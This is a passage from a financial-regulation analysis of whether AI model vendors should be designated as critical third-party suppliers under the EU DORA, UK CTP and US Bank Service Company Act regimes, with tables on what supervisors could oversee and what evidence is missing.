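Meanwhile, the authorities are adding AI to their oversight of the 19 suppliers they already oversee. They have questioned relevant suppliers about frontier models and used the answers to set priorities for their 2027 oversight plan, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They have also begun adding AI risks to their examination methods, and expect to test in the 2027 examinations whether suppliers are prepared for these risks.

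That work is mostly about attackers' use of AI. An examiner might ask Amazon how quickly it can patch a flaw found by an AI model, without asking how much notice banks get before a model becomes unavailable on its cloud. The existing powers would also cover the question about notice, because they extend to the continuity of services.

### The UK test and process

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could endanger financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight. Parliament created a regime for this oversight in 2023. The Treasury may designate a supplier under the regime only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

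HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on a vendor's services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The law sets no percentage thresholds, which gives the Treasury more freedom than the EU authorities have but makes it harder for a vendor to predict whether it will be designated.

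The process normally starts when the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA recommend a supplier for designation, although the Treasury can act without a recommendation. If the Treasury thinks the case has merit, it invites the supplier to respond, usually within three months, and then generally takes up to three more months to decide. The Treasury designates a supplier through regulations, which are made public but need no vote in Parliament. The regulators can later recommend removing the designation.

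The Treasury designates a whole company as a critical third party (CTP), but the regulators mainly oversee the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury tells the company by letter which services it considers material, and the regulators review that selection periodically. The guidance provides for a public list of designated companies but does not mention publishing the services. An outsider may therefore know that a cloud host is a CTP without knowing whether oversight covers its language model service.

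### What a UK designation requires

The UK regulators' rules for critical third parties (CTPs) have been in force since January 2025. They cover governance, risk management, supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to services, mapping, incidents and the end of a service. A CTP must also assess its own compliance every year and test how it would cope with severe disruption.

The rules on changes and ending a service would probably matter most to a model vendor. The vendor would need a systematic way to manage changes to its model, and arrangements to help financial firms leave in an orderly way. It is debatable whether retiring one version counts as ending a service, because the vendor would still be selling access to its other models.

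A critical third party (CTP) must report an incident to the regulators and the affected firms if it seriously disrupts a service the regulators oversee, or seriously affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' data or other assets. The CTP must then update them as the situation changes and send a final report once the incident is over. A serious enough outage at a designated model vendor would clearly qualify, but an update that made the model reject more valid claims would qualify only if the regulators treated bad answers as disruption.

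These reports could fill part of the gap in banks' own reporting. Fifty banks might each consider their share of a fault too small to report, but a vendor that saw refusals rise at all fifty would have far more reason to report it.

UK regulators can order a critical third party (CTP) to take or avoid specific actions, which goes further than the EU's recommendations. They can't fine it, but they can publicly censure it or, in serious cases, restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms. A restriction or ban would hurt those firms in the same way as an EU order to stop using a supplier.

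### The nine UK suppliers and the Treasury Committee

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for waiting to see how AI in finance would develop. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee called on it to designate the financial sector's critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

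The government has acted on the cloud part of that recommendation. The first four designations took effect on 13 July and covered companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The other five followed on 17 November. They are BlackRock, an asset manager that also sells investment software; Bloomberg, which supplies market data; and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment or back-office technology.

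None of the nine is a specialist model vendor. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but their cloud businesses would have qualified them for designation anyway. The government expects the number of designated companies to remain small.

The Treasury will almost certainly miss the committee's deadline for specialist vendors unless it is already considering a recommendation from regulators. Recommendations take about six months to process, so regulators would have had to make one by around June. A recommendation made in early December would probably lead to a decision in June 2027.

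Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg are on both the UK and EU lists, so the same engineers may have to answer similar questions from two sets of supervisors. Business Quarter reports that the European and UK authorities signed a memorandum in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight. Cooperation would be especially useful for the example bank's assistant, because a fault in its model could affect the EU and UK businesses at the same time. However, the memorandum can't help supervisors share information about a vendor that neither side oversees.

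### Why the US has no list

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform certain services, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself on its own premises. The regulator doesn't need to designate the supplier first, because the power applies to the service.

Examiners can look at how a supplier protects data, manages changes and recovers from failures. The agencies jointly examine the largest suppliers, selected by risk, and share the otherwise confidential results with the banks that use those suppliers. These powers extend to cloud companies. According to the Wall Street Journal, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

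The Act's list of services determines whether they extend to model vendors, as it does for incident notices. The case for covering a vendor is stronger if it processes a bank's messages itself than if it only licenses its model to a host. The Act also covers work that a bank arranges "by contract or otherwise", which gives examiners some basis for following the work from a bank's direct supplier to a subcontractor.

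The power is also limited to banks' suppliers. The Act gives no similar authority to state insurance regulators or the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal regulator of credit unions had a temporary power over suppliers, but it expired at the end of 2001. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, repeatedly asked Congress to restore that power.

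Existing US designation powers don't fit technology suppliers well. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate companies for stricter supervision, but only if their business is mostly financial. It can also designate systems that transfer, clear or settle payments and securities. In 2019 Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked it to use this second power for the large cloud companies, but it has not done so. A model vendor would be an even worse fit, because a model that answers questions about a disputed charge doesn't settle payments.

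The US could most easily send inspectors to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no procedure for declaring either company critical to its banks. The closest current proposal, the agencies' draft guidance of September 2026 on third-party relationships, deals with how banks manage their suppliers. It would not create a list of critical suppliers or impose duties on any supplier.

### Whether oversight of a host reaches its models

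Regulators in all three jurisdictions can already examine the main cloud hosts, so they might not need to designate model vendors if supervising those hosts were enough. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities may be able to oversee companies further down the chain by examining how a designated supplier subcontracts. It also notes that major outages, including one on the day the EU list appeared, have shown how much firms depend on such companies.

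DORA lets a host's overseer ask for information about companies to which the host outsources work, and make recommendations about planned subcontracting. But a host may argue that it outsources nothing to the model vendor, because it licenses the model and runs it on its own machines. Even if the overseer rejected that argument, its recommendations would still go to the host rather than the vendor.

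The limits depend on what goes wrong with the example bank's assistant.

| Problem | What the host's overseer could do |
|---|---|
| The host's region fails, or it has too little capacity | Examine the cause and recommend changes |
| The host's filter blocks honest complaints | Examine it as part of service quality |
| The vendor retires the model at short notice | Recommend that the host warn customers earlier; it cannot make the vendor keep the model available |
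| A new version rejects more valid claims | Ask how the host checks new models; it cannot inspect the vendor's own tests |
| The vendor's own service fails | Nothing for banks that buy directly from the vendor |
| A government orders the vendor to cut off foreign customers | Nothing to restore access |

The overseer can therefore examine most of what the host does but little of what the model vendor does. It can examine more when one group does both. Under DORA, a group's services are assessed as a whole, and Google sells its own models through its designated cloud business, so an overseer can question Google about the machines and, to a large extent, about the model. If a bank runs Anthropic's model on Google's cloud, the overseer can question Google only about Google's part of the service.

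The UK has a similar limit. A designated host must manage the risks in its supply chain, so regulators can ask how it would cope if a vendor withdrew a model. But they can't direct the vendor unless the Treasury designates it too.

The EU authorities could designate a model vendor as a CTPP, rather than work through the host, even if every European bank bought the vendor's model through Amazon or Google. DORA counts firms that rely on a supplier indirectly, through subcontracting, and the rules on the designation criteria state that subcontractors can become CTPPs themselves. The authorities would first have to use the registers to find the banks that rely on the vendor, which may be missing from them or appear under several names.

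### Arguments for and against designation

The Treasury Committee calls most directly for designation. The Financial Policy Committee's 2021 argument about cloud companies also applies to models, because a few vendors supply services that many firms need, and no single customer can see or control the combined risk. Evidence of the vendors' market shares is incomplete, but the October 2025 outage at Amazon showed that a fault at one technology supplier can affect several UK banks at once.

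Designation would give supervisors information they can't get from banks. A vendor knows which versions it plans to retire, how much spare capacity it has and whether a fault is affecting hundreds of customers. Supervisors could also ask whether the vendor could serve every bank that names it as a fallback.

Vendors may also benefit, which could explain the interest Andries described. Answering one overseer is easier than answering slightly different questionnaires from hundreds of banks, though banks would still carry out their own checks on a designated vendor. Vendors may also hope customers will treat designation as a mark of quality.

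Direct supervision might lead a bank to relax its own checks because it assumes that the authorities have approved the vendor. Because of this risk, UK regulators prohibited CTPs from implying that designation is an endorsement. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* stresses that a financial firm's own responsibility does not change when its supplier becomes a CTPP. The example bank would still have to test its assistant, because an overseer that examines a vendor's general procedures won't know whether the model applies the bank's refund rules correctly.

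Cost is a weaker objection for the largest vendors. DORA requires CTPPs to pay for their oversight through fees that reflect their turnover, and examinations also take up staff time. Doing similar work for several authorities could cost them more. Bloomberg faces this overlap because it is on the EU list and has also been designated in the UK. Its European director, Constantin Cotzias, responded to the UK designation by saying that "a coherent global approach will be key", according to Wraight.

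Public authorities have limited resources too. PayTechLaw puts the EU team at about 30 supervisors from 2026, or roughly 1.6 for each of the 19 suppliers, although national authorities also contribute staff to the examination teams. Examining a model vendor requires expertise in testing language models, as well as in data centres and contracts. If the authorities designated several vendors without hiring such specialists, they might mainly check whether the paperwork was complete.

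A further objection is that AI law already covers these companies. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Commission first used its new enforcement powers to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A financial overseer would also ask about cybersecurity, so the vendor would face some duplication.

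The AI Act and DORA have different purposes, however. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models address dangers to society, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. They don't require a vendor to give banks twelve weeks' notice before retiring a model or to keep enough capacity for peak demand. The European Supervisory Authorities, which present the two laws as working together, could reduce duplication by using the Commission's findings on security and concentrating on continuity. DORA instructs overseers to avoid duplicating work under the EU's general cybersecurity directive, but it has no matching instruction for the AI Act, which came later.

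The most serious objection is that regulators have limited power over foreign companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The problem would be greater for a model vendor whose staff, research and most important decisions are in the US. The UK has directly designated two American companies, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., but enforcing an order against such a company would still depend largely on its wish to keep doing business in the UK.

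A European designation could not have stopped the US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. At best, an overseer could have learned in advance which firms used the models, asked the vendor how it would separate domestic from foreign customers, and warned firms that had no fallback. These steps would still have helped during the 18-day suspension.

These arguments support designating a vendor once many firms depend on it for critical services, mainly because supervisors would gain information. They give less reason to expect that designation would improve the model's answers, because financial supervisors have no agreed standard for accuracy and an examination every year or so would miss most changes in the model's behaviour.

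### Applying the criteria to a model vendor

The Paris officials expect AI developers to qualify in future, but public evidence doesn't show whether any already do. The first EU test counts only use in critical or important functions. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms worldwide used OpenAI's models. If the same share of European banks did, OpenAI would reach the 10% threshold for the number of customers once about 13% of its bank customers used its models for such functions. Google would need about 18% and Anthropic about 29%, because fewer firms in the survey used their models.

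Those proportions are plausible, especially as a supplier needs to reach the threshold in only one category of firm, and some categories are small. If a category had 15 members, two customers would be enough, provided they also held 10% of its assets. The largest vendors could probably meet the tests on systemically important firms too, but surveys don't name the banks and clearing houses that use a model for critical work.

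Difficulty of replacement is the hardest test to predict. Several vendors sell capable models, so each bank may honestly report that it has an alternative. If many banks name the same one, it may still lack the capacity to serve them all, and a count that considers firms one at a time could miss this. The example bank currently describes its model as highly complex to replace, but it could describe it as easy to replace once a second vendor is running live. If enough banks did the same, the first vendor might no longer qualify. That would be reasonable if the fallbacks worked, but a bank can underestimate how hard it would be to switch.

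The UK test requires a judgement about how much damage a vendor's failure would do. Suppose UK banks with 50 million customers between them all used one vendor for assistants like the example bank's and had no fallback. A three-hour outage would annoy customers but hardly threaten the financial system. An 18-day suspension would leave about 495,000 disputes waiting, 25 times the example bank's backlog. Customers could still use their accounts, so stability would probably not be at risk, but confidence might suffer if the delays followed a wave of card fraud.

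| Evidence needed | Best available source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using the vendor for critical services | EU registers | Vendors behind software companies and hosts; consistent names |
| Systemically important customers | EU registers, or the vendor's own records | Any published count |
| Ease of replacement | Firms' own ratings in the registers | Tests of whether one vendor could absorb another's customers |
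| Harm if the vendor fails | UK firms' tests of their impact tolerances | Results for several firms losing the same vendor together |
| Number and type of UK users | Supplier registers from March 2027 | Complete supply chains behind each firm's direct supplier |

Supervisors could collect much of the missing evidence without new law. The EU authorities may use any information they have, in addition to the registers, and could ask the designated hosts which financial firms use each model. UK regulators could ask the largest banks for this evidence now. If they wait for the supplier registers instead, the Treasury's six-month process makes it unlikely that a vendor will be designated on that evidence before autumn 2027.
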